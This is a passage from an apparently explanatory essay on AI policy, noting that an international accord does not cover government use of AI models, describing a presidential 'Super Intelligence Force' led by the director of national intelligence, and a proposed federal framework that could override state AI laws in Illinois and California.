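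Nearly all these measures reduce the danger from companies. None of the accord's four layers covers how the government uses the models it buys, and the EU leaves military uses to its member states. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring. Its leaders owe their posts or their influence to the president, and Clayton oversees agencies that want to use the models.

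The White House has also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, according to an automatically written summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). The framework was still a proposal in July. If Congress enacted it without adding its own audits, the laws in Illinois and California could lose their force, and the remaining American checks on AI companies would mostly be promises to a president whom those companies have good reason to please.
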